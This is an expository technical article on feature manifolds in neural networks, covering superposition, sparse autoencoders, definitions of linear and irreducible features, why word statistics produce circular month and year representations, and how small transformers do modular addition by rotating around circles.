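# Nonlinear feature manifolds: neural representations that are not single linear directions

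## The linear picture and three ways a representation can depart from it

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers mean. They often assume that a network stores each concept as a single direction in a high-dimensional space and represents several concepts at once by adding their directions together. Feature manifolds do not fit that assumption as it is usually stated. A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of points along which the value of one concept varies, such as a circle for the days of the week or a winding curve for the years of a century. Researchers have found such shapes in small networks trained on arithmetic and in large language models. These findings may refute the assumption itself or only a careless wording of it, depending on exactly what the assumption is.

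### Directions, superposition and the tools that look for them

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input position. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each position holds one token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers most often study activations in the transformer's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being about cats, a sentence being a question, or the month being April.

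Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the linear picture its best-known form. Each feature has a fixed vector vᵢ, its direction. When features are active with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, the activation is

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Only the step from features to activation is linear here. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

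Under this formula, a network with two neurons can represent three features, such as "cat", "happy" and "question". Their directions can be set 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for happy and (−0.5, −0.87) for question. A text only about a cat produces the activation (1, 0). Each feature is read back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. This gives 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both errors. A text about a happy cat produces the activation (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for happy and −1 for question. The ReLU correctly sets the question reading to 0, but the cat and happy readings are half their true strength, an error called interference.

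Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features that would interfere with each other are then rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were sparser, networks of this kind began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions.

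Superposition also explains why single neurons are often hard to interpret. In the example, the second neuron responds to both happy and question, which makes it polysemantic. A monosemantic neuron or direction responds to one human-understandable property. The cat direction is monosemantic even though other features share its two neurons, so researchers look for directions rather than single neurons.

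Two tools dominate that search. A linear probe is a linear function that a researcher trains to read a known property from activations; it needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active directions out of a large learned set, its dictionary. Training looks for an encoder W and a dictionary D that minimise

‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(xW)

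The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises many active entries in z. In the three-feature example, the ideal dictionary would have three rows, one for each direction. In a comment published alongside Elhage and colleagues' paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder recovered the right directions almost exactly from toy data like this. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

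### One hypothesis, two claims

The linear representation hypothesis combines the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, so that its possible values lie along a line, with the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of features. Either claim can be false while the other is true. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) disputes the first claim and keeps the second.

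*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) instead challenges the idea that features occupy separable directions at all. It adopts Lewis Smith's distinction between the weak hypothesis, that networks encode some concepts linearly, and the strong hypothesis, that they encode all concepts linearly. Nobody in this debate contests the weak version. One good counterexample refutes the strong version, but it doesn't show how common exceptions are, which someone choosing an interpretability method needs to know.

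### Flat subspaces, curved manifolds and inseparable codes

The mildest departure is a feature that needs a flat subspace of two or more dimensions. Engels and colleagues rewrite the sum so that each feature may be a short vector:

x(t) = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(t)

Here t is the input, fᵢ(t) is a vector with dᵢ entries, and Vᵢ is a matrix with dᵢ columns that maps those entries into activation space. If every feature has one entry, each matrix is a single column vᵢ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The general formula is part of their multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, which also requires the subspaces to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that a unit vector from one and a unit vector from another have a dot product of at most some small δ. Features must also be independent of each other on the inputs where they occur together, and each must be irreducible, a term that needs its own definition.

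In theory, features with more dimensions are harder to pack into the same space. A d-dimensional space can hold on the order of e^(Cdδ²) nearly orthogonal directions, where C is a constant. For features of up to D dimensions, the construction by Engels and colleagues guarantees only (1/D)·e^(C(d/D²)δ²) subspaces, so moving from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. They infer that models will use multi-dimensional features only where a concept requires them. This inference is not firm, because the count assumes that every feature has the maximum dimension, and their appendix reports a large gap between what they can guarantee and what they can rule out.

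A flat subspace fixes where a feature's activations may lie, but most of it may stay empty. If a feature encoded someone's position in a round field, its values would fill a disc. The day of the week needs only the rim. A circle is a one-dimensional object that happens to take up a plane, and this is the next departure: a curved manifold inside a subspace. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the general case as an additive mixture of manifolds:

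x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few active concepts i, with mᵢ ∈ Mᵢ

Mᵢ is the manifold of concept i, mᵢ is the point on it that matches the current input, and fᵢ is now a map that places this point in activation space. Each manifold has its own intrinsic dimension and lies in a flat subspace of kᵢ dimensions. Superposition occurs when the kᵢ add up to more than d.

The linear picture is the special case in which each Mᵢ is a ray, the set of all non-negative multiples of a vector vᵢ. Picking a point on the ray means picking a number sᵢ ≥ 0, so the sum is s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …, as before. If Mᵢ is a circle, its term is instead cos(θ)·u + sin(θ)·w, where u and w are fixed perpendicular vectors. The term still consists of fixed vectors and coefficients, but the two coefficients can't vary freely because their squares must add up to one. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a case where they can prove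 things, and do not claim that real networks obey it. They call the word "manifold" itself "partly convention" and "partly hope".

Measured manifolds tend to bend through more dimensions than their intrinsic dimension requires. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took activations for the years 1900 to 1999 from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found a single curve that bends through at least three dimensions. The order of the points along the curve matched the order of the years almost perfectly, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. They also replotted the weekday and month circles of Engels and colleagues, using Mistral 7B, and found that the circles bend through a third dimension that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

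In both of these departures, the contributions of different concepts still add, and each concept keeps to its own subspace. A code that no fixed subspace separates gives up that property. An appendix by Elhage and colleagues offers a toy version, which packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean rounding down, and Z is a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the result is t = 0.352. The first decimal place holds a coarse copy of x, and the remaining digits hold y. Because t is a single number, x and y have no separate directions, and every linear reading of t mixes them. A network cannot compute the jumps in the rounding step exactly, but it can approximate them closely with steep slopes. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks learn a related code, in which the size of a token's vector marks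 its place in the sequence.

A linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong property, so its failure does not establish that a code is nonlinear. A transformer trained on moves of the board game Othello seemed to have a nonlinear code because a probe with a hidden layer could read the board from its activations, while linear probes could not. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes succeed when they classify pieces as "my colour" or "the opponent's colour" instead of black or white. The model plays both sides, so "my colour" switches between black and white with every move. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic had predicted that a different set of features would turn out to be linear.

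### When a feature is irreducible

Activations that fill a plane are weak evidence for a two-dimensional feature, because two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane. The definition by Engels and colleagues excludes such cases. It considers the cloud of points that a feature produces over the input distribution. The feature is separable if the cloud can be rotated and shifted so that its coordinates split into two statistically independent groups a and b, with p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is a mixture if the cloud consists of two parts that never occur together, one of which is confined to fewer dimensions. A feature that is neither is irreducible.

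Noisy data never meet these conditions exactly, so two indices measure how close they come. The separability index is

S = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a provides about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations and all ways of dividing the coordinates. A value near zero means that some rotation makes the two groups almost independent. The mixture index is

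M = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

with the maximum over all vectors v and offsets c. Geometrically, one lays a thin strip across the cloud wherever it catches the most points, and M is the share of points inside. The number ε sets how thin the strip is relative to the typical distance of the points from its centre line. A large share suggests that much of the feature lives in something flatter than the whole space.

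The first example is a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points. Rotating it so that its long and short axes line up with the coordinates always makes the coordinates independent, so S is zero and the feature is separable. The mixture index does not detect this, because with ε = 0.1 the best strip contains only about 8% of the points. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as a natural case, since the two properties occur together without forming one concept.

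A one-hot code fails for the other reason. Suppose a model represents the current token's language with one axis for each of seven equally common languages. A French token sits at 1 on the French axis and 0 on the other six. The axes are not independent, since a 1 on one rules out a 1 on any other. But a thin slab at zero on the French axis contains every non-French token, or six out of seven tokens, so M is at least 86%. The feature is therefore a mixture, and seven yes-or-no features describe it better.

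If seven values are instead spaced equally around a circle, a straight line passes through at most two of them. A strip with ε = 0.1 also contains at most two, so M stays at 29%. However the two perpendicular axes are rotated, knowing the position on one leaves at most two candidates for the position on the other, and the mutual information never falls below about 1.95 bits. The circle is therefore irreducible by both measures, although it has the same number of values as the language code and differs only in how they are arranged.

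In practice, the indices help narrow down which clusters to inspect. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions from GPT-2 by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The clusters for days, months and years, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. That is a good result for an automatic search, though several higher-scoring clusters have no obvious meaning.

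A deeper limit is that the definition is purely statistical. It depends on which inputs occur, not on what the network does with the feature. If a corpus mentioned only towns along one slanting coast, latitude and longitude would become strongly dependent, even though the model had not changed. The paper also considers a definition based on interventions, which change activations during a run and measure the effect on the output. This means finding the smallest subspace whose contents can be swapped between two prompts to swap their answers. The paper sets this definition aside because it requires choosing a task and a set of prompts, whereas the statistical tests can run unsupervised. A high score therefore identifies a candidate, and only an intervention can show that the network uses it.

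### What "nonlinear" should mean

Olah replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He thought the definition in the superposition paper, which he co-wrote, had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed using "linear" only for the mathematical behaviour, which means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. Under this definition, a linear feature can have more than one dimension.

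A weekday circle can be linear by this standard. This requires that adding the cat direction moves the circle without deforming it, and that a fainter mention of Tuesday gives a shorter vector pointing the same way. Every point of the manifold then lies on a ray from zero, and the rays together form a cone. Modell and colleagues write each active feature's contribution as ρ(x)·v(x), where ρ measures how strongly the feature is present and the unit vector v encodes which value it has. If v is constant, this reduces to the one-directional picture. Measurements by Engels and colleagues also fit this reading. In their day, month and year clusters, the direction of greatest variation was an intensity that appeared as the circle's radius, and they remark that a cone best describes the overall structure. An additive mixture of manifolds is a slightly weaker idea, because it requires contributions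 to add but doesn't specify how they scale.

Olah draws the line here for a practical reason. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if multi-dimensional features exist, but if features do not add and scale, basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights become open again. His view also explains why linear probes and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change behaviour) work on concepts that are manifolds. Each point on the circle, such as Tuesday, has a ray that is a direction like any other, and the circle has infinitely many of these directions, none of them special.

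Many one-dimensional features could describe the same points as the circle, so it is unclear why the circle should count as one feature. Olah tentatively suggests that the reason is continuity. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would favour a single feature. He is "not at all confident" that any of these definitions will last.

Engels and colleagues accept much of this in a footnote to the later version of their paper. They also changed a paragraph about "nonlinear features" to one about "multi-dimensional features", and changed the title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* for publication. Csordás and colleagues agree with Olah about which claim matters, and chose their counterexample accordingly. Usage has not settled, however, and Bhalla and colleagues place curved manifolds outside the linear representation hypothesis,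 partly because distances between points on a manifold carry meaning, whereas the hypothesis is mainly about directions.

Olah's usage seems better because it puts the boundary where existing methods would break. Although the circle is a nonlinear shape, its contribution to an activation can still be an ordinary term in a sum, which is not true of an inseparable code.

### Stored linearly and readable linearly

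A feature that adds and scales properly may still be hard to recover with a linear probe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Linear representation means the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means a linear probe can recover each feature's strength from the activation, up to a small error.

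The direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose cat has the vector (1, 0) and happy has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and a text contains cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1. The activation is then (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with cat's own vector is 2.6, which is too high because the two feature vectors overlap. The probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 2 because it is perpendicular to happy. Accurate reading therefore requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors, though the feature vectors themselves may overlap a good deal.

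With more features than dimensions, exact readings are no longer possible for every combination, and storing features as a sum can take fewer neurons than making them linearly readable. Suppose a layer must hold m features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of neurons proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that the number must grow almost as fast as k², and that k²·log(m) suffices up to a constant. Ten times as many simultaneously active features can therefore require up to a hundred times as many neurons with linear decoding, but only about ten times as many with unrestricted decoding. A layer can still hold exponentially many features in either case, so superposition remains possible even with linear decoding. But a network could store features as a sum and pack them too densely for any set of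 linear probes to recover.

Manifolds also make reading harder because neighbouring points are nearly parallel. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a probe that points at Tuesday returns 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday. For this reason, Olah considered adding "almost linearly readable" as a third criterion but left the matter open. How the manifold bends also affects which quantities a probe can read. Linear probes can recover the sine and cosine of an angle from a circle, but not the angle itself. In an example from Modell and colleagues, a linear probe can read a value z between 0 and 1 from a simple arc, but the curve has to bend into another dimension if the next layer also uses z².

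### Constraints and learned optimization

This bears on a proposal to make networks interpretable from the start by training them under a monosemanticity constraint, a penalty or architectural limit meant to make each neuron, direction or weight carry one meaning. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer built monosemantic toy models, and in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues they suggested that, at least in some limits, monosemanticity may have no drawback. But the features in their toy models were single numbers. A circle has no single direction for such a constraint to isolate, so the constraint might break it into separate detectors, leave it intact, or lead to some code that current tools would miss. Which of these happens matters more if a network has acquired learned optimization, an internal search or planning procedure, because that procedure could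 then work on representations that the constraint was supposed to make readable. Elhage and colleagues thought that nonlinear codes would pose a fundamental problem for interpretability only if a model carried out complex computation entirely within one, which they suspected was unlikely. Whether they are right about curved manifolds and inseparable codes in trained networks is an empirical question.

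## Why training produces circles and curves

A network might represent the months as a circle because it computes with that circle. The circle could also result simply from how often the names of months appear near each other in text, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers have used this second explanation to predict the shapes of some manifolds from word counts.

### From word counts to vectors

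The theory begins with word embedding models, which are older and much simpler than today's language models. A word embedding model such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, its embedding, and has no further layers to process these vectors. It learns only from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear within a few words of each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work with a normalised table of these counts. The entry for words i and j is

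Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if they appeared independently. The entry is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they appear together more often. Training adjusts the embeddings to bring the dot product of any two words' vectors as close as possible to their entry in the table.

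With fewer dimensions than words, the match can't be exact, and the best one comes from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that only gets rescaled when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector with a large eigenvalue, multiplied by the square root of that eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's embedding. These eigenvectors therefore determine the geometry of the embeddings.

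For most groups of words, a computer has to find the eigenvectors numerically. Months are easier, because how often two of them appear together depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and February co-occur about as often as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, since moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged. On a cycle, the eigenvectors of such a table are waves, whatever numbers it contains.

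### Twelve items on a cycle

Suppose twelve items sit on a cycle. Each has similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to each of its two neighbours and 0 to everything else. Number the items j = 0 to 11, and give item j the value cos(2πkj/12), which is a wave that completes k periods around the cycle. Multiplying by the similarity table adds to each item's value half the sum of its neighbours' values:

cos(2πkj/12) + ½[cos(2πk(j−1)/12) + cos(2πk(j+1)/12)] = (1 + cos(2πk/12)) · cos(2πkj/12)

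The same wave comes back, multiplied by a constant. It is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

λₖ = 1 + cos(2πk/12)

For k from 0 to 6, the eigenvalues are 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0. The sine and cosine waves with the same k share an eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs, except at k = 0 and k = 6.

The k = 0 wave gives every item the same coordinate, so it doesn't distinguish them, and researchers usually remove it by subtracting the average vector. The largest remaining pair is k = 1, whose coordinates for item j are proportional to cos(30°·j) and sin(30°·j). These coordinates place the twelve items evenly around a circle.

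The circle accounts for only 37% of the remaining variance, and the k = 2 pair accounts for another 30%. In the plane of the k = 2 pair, the items go around twice, so items 0 and 6 land on the same spot. A three-dimensional plot can show one of the pair's two coordinates as height. The circle then rises at items 0 and 6 and dips at items 3 and 9, like the rim of a saddle. Flat plots of month circles don't show these ripples.

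The example involves no task and no calculation with the items. A table of similarities is enough to produce the circle and its ripples.

### Months and years in real text

Karkada and colleagues built their table from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most frequent words. For both months and historical years, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. From this they calculate how large each wave should be. For months, the amplitude of the wave with k periods is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²k²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. Slow waves are the largest, so the two leading coordinates show a circle and the ripples appear only in further coordinates.

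The sequence of years has a beginning and an end, so its curve is open and the curve's waves don't complete a whole number of periods. The theory predicts that any two coordinates of the year embeddings, plotted against each other, trace looping figures known as Lissajous curves. The Wikipedia embeddings trace these figures, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that these years are not interchangeable with others, and this break in the symmetry distorts the curve. This is good evidence for the theory, since an unrelated cause of the curve would not be expected to produce kinks there.

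The waves also help explain why linear probes can read dates and map coordinates. A linear probe can't recover an angle from a plain circle, but it can add waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a one-dimensional concept, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of coordinates the probe can use.

Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has a similar month circle and a similar curve of years in its activations. In the word embeddings, "May" is out of place because it is also a common verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the plane of the circle. In Gemma, the prompt makes the meaning clear, so May falls among the other months.

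The simplest version of the theory assumes a table without negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The predicted waves have the right frequencies and relative sizes, but usually the wrong overall scale. The proofs apply only to word embeddings. For Gemma, the evidence is that its shapes match the predictions.

### Removing the months' own counts

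If the circle came only from how often months appear with each other, erasing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every month–month entry in the table to its chance level, which removed the information about which months go together. This edit is milder than removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, as they describe it, because deleting a sentence would also delete the counts that link its months to its other words.

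With 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their dot products were close to the counts that the edit had erased.

The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" show the opposite pattern, so each seasonal word provides some information about where the months lie in the year. Ten strongly seasonal words, together with the twelve months, were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

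Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that raises or lowers the probability of many words at once. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit always changes only 144 entries, so it barely disturbs the leading eigenvectors when the seasonal vocabulary is large. The embeddings also compress 25,000 words into 1,000 dimensions, so they can fit only the strongest patterns in the table, which the whole seasonal vocabulary shapes. With one dimension per word, they could reproduce the erased entries as zeros.

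Many words together therefore produce the month circle, so filtering a few kinds of sentence out of the training text would probably not prevent it.

### Symmetries other than a cycle

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all the shifts of a calendar. If a co-occurrence table stays the same under every transformation in a group, the embeddings consist of the group's irreducible representations, the basic matrix patterns that make up all its other representations. For a cycle, these patterns are the waves of the twelve-item example.

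The musical test uses the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) in 371 Bach chorales. The symmetry group consists of transposition, which moves a chord up or down, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. The chorales obey this symmetry only approximately, but a table forced to obey it exactly still explains 82% of the variation in the measured table. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords. The strongest pair of circles follows the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory. The predicted and measured positions of the chords have an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, the similarity is 0.91.

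The evidence is weaker for the night sky. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that several large language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues predicted that the sphere would also have ripples in the form of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere's surface, and found them in the expected order in five of the seven models. They then looked for the sphere in word embeddings made from astronomy books, where the measured and true positions had an average similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the objects. But they used only four of 24 books, chosen because their word counts already correlated with the angles between objects in the sky. A far larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such correlation. The book results show that text can contain the sphere, but not that the models learned it from such text.

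Storan and colleagues also point out that most families of words may lack this symmetry. Their theorems, like the earlier ones, apply to word embeddings, not to a language model's activations.

### Why the curve bends

Word statistics determine which items a network should represent similarly. The network must also fit those similarities into a limited number of dimensions, which is another reason for curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text, a quantity with about 150 values.

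One dimension is too few to represent the counts well. If they lay along a ray, with neighbours far enough apart to distinguish, the vector for 150 would have to be enormously longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also repeatedly rescale their activations to a similar length, which removes much of the difference between points on a ray. A separate dimension for every count would keep them distinct, but it would use more dimensions than necessary and wouldn't reflect that 41 and 42 are nearly the same. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise. In Haiku, six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among the average activations for the different counts.

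For the twelve-item example, the table below compares the intended similarity between items at each distance with their similarity after compression. The three-dimensional version keeps the constant wave and the k = 1 pair, and the five-dimensional version adds the k = 2 pair. All values are rescaled so that each item has similarity 1 to itself.

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
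| Intended | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three dimensions | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

In three dimensions, neighbours are hard to tell apart. The extra pair of waves separates them better, but the similarity dips below zero and then rises again for items on the far side of the cycle. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the oscillation that follows a sharp peak in a signal. Ripples in the curve and ringing in its dot products are the same effect. The rippled curve is the closest five-dimensional match to the intended table, because keeping the waves with the largest eigenvalues minimizes the total squared error.

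Gurnee and colleagues obtained the same pattern from a physical simulation that does not use eigenvectors. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space and linked them in a closed chain. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled loop whose similarities showed the same ringing. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the loop bend more. On a sphere in three dimensions, the loop took the shape of a baseball seam.

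Both constructions optimise for making near neighbours similar and everything else dissimilar, and assume that this is what the network needs. That assumption is reasonable for a character count, and the comparison with Haiku supports it. Waves like those in the twelve-item example explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as any directions can. Some of the shortfall arises because Haiku's curve is uneven and represents large counts more coarsely than small ones.

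### Distance along the curve

Ringing makes straight-line similarity a poor guide to how closely two values are related. In the five-dimensional example, items six steps apart are more similar than items four steps apart. Modell and colleagues propose measuring distance along the curve instead. Their argument assumes only that cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between two values when that distance is small. For two vectors u and v of length one,

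‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d²

The length of a short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the difference between the concept's values at its two ends. This factor is the same everywhere, so the short steps add up to a total length proportional to the total difference in value.

Modell and colleagues tested this on days of the year, using embeddings from an OpenAI model. Distances along the curve matched distances in the calendar with a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, the ordinary distance between years did not fit, because recent years were further apart along the curve. A logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, gave a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale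 after the simpler one had failed, so the high correlation describes the curve more than it confirms a prediction.

The stretching also shows that translation symmetry is only approximate for years, since exact symmetry would make every step equally long. The two theories also differ in that Karkada and colleagues use an exponential fall-off, which has a sharp point at distance zero, while Modell and colleagues require a smooth function. A continuous curve that followed the exponential exactly would be infinitely jagged and have no finite length. Keeping only the slow waves smooths it. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues usually had to project embeddings onto a few dimensions before distances made sense, though they suspect the remaining dimensions contain richer kinds of meaning.

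### Correlated features in superposition

The standard picture of superposition did not predict ordered circles. In most of the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained, features occurred independently, so interference was only noise. They noticed that correlated features sometimes merged, but had no general theory of such cases. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can help when features occur together. If a passage contains "December", it is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a network that reconstructs "Christmas" partly from the "December" direction will often be right.

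They first trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on twelve features with cyclic correlations. When the compressed version had fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, an arrangement also seen with independent features. With twelve, each feature had its own direction.

A larger autoencoder learned to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. With 1,000 dimensions, it arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months in which they fall. The contributions of all twelve months to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the autoencoder doesn't wrongly output "Christmas" for a passage that lists the months. With more dimensions, this circle also disappeared. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours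 these shared arrangements. The sum of squared weights is about d when each of d features has a full-length direction, but only about m when the shared patterns are stored in m dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues attribute the circle to limited space, whereas in the theory of Karkada and colleagues it would exist even with unlimited space. The difference comes from the training objectives. An autoencoder with enough space does best by keeping words apart, but a word embedding model is trained to match the co-occurrence table however much space it has. A language model has neither objective, so it is unclear how much its circles depend on limited space.

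### What a circle is evidence of

Circles also appear where the data contain no correlations to explain them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers occurred only once, so no two numbers were associated more than any others, but the network's representations of the numbers still formed circles. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when the researchers kept only the directions that hold the relevant sines and cosines, and to 3% when they removed those directions.

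They call such features value-coding, because a linear probe can read a numerical value from them, and contrast them with presence-coding features, which only mark whether something is there. These labels don't separate the cases cleanly, because a linear probe can also read sines and cosines from a month circle that came entirely from word counts. The cases differ in whether correlations in the data already predict the shape, and Prieto and colleagues recommend checking for this.

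The correlations among months predict a circle, so finding one in a language model is not by itself evidence that the model computes with it. Word embeddings, for example, contain the circle but have no later layers that could use it.

A circle inherited from text could still be useful for addition. In the twelve-item example, rotating the k = 1 plane by 30 degrees and the k = 2 plane by 60 degrees moves every item to the position of the next, so one linear map adds one to any item. Gurnee and colleagues note that an arbitrary curve with the same amount of bending would not generally allow this. A language model that gets its month circle from text already has a representation suited to adding months, whether or not it uses the circle that way. Such a mechanism is easier to study in networks trained on modular addition, because their circles can come only from the task.

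## How small networks add numbers by rotating around circles

Modular addition wraps around at a number called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 is 2. The task is small enough that researchers can test a network on every possible input, and it is the clearest known case of a network using a circle for part of its computation.

### Addition by angles

When the numbers 0 to 11 sit 30° apart around a circle, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. The wrap-around needs no separate step, since a full turn leads back to the starting point.

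A network holds coordinates rather than angles. If w is the angle between neighbours, the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). To add two angles, the network needs the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 8 and 6, the coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The identities give (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60°.

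The network also has to turn this point into an answer. It gives each candidate c a score, called a logit, and picks the candidate with the highest one. The dot product of the point with the candidate's position on the circle works as a score, because it equals

cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate. For 8 + 6, the candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. Once a and b are represented as points on the circle, the only nonlinear step is multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b.

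### The circles in a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found these identities in a one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. The network has four attention heads, which move information between positions, followed by a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

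The embeddings consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each frequency k arranges the numbers around a circle, with consecutive numbers k/113 of a full turn apart, so each number has a position on five circles. The final map from neurons to logits has only ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along these directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations.

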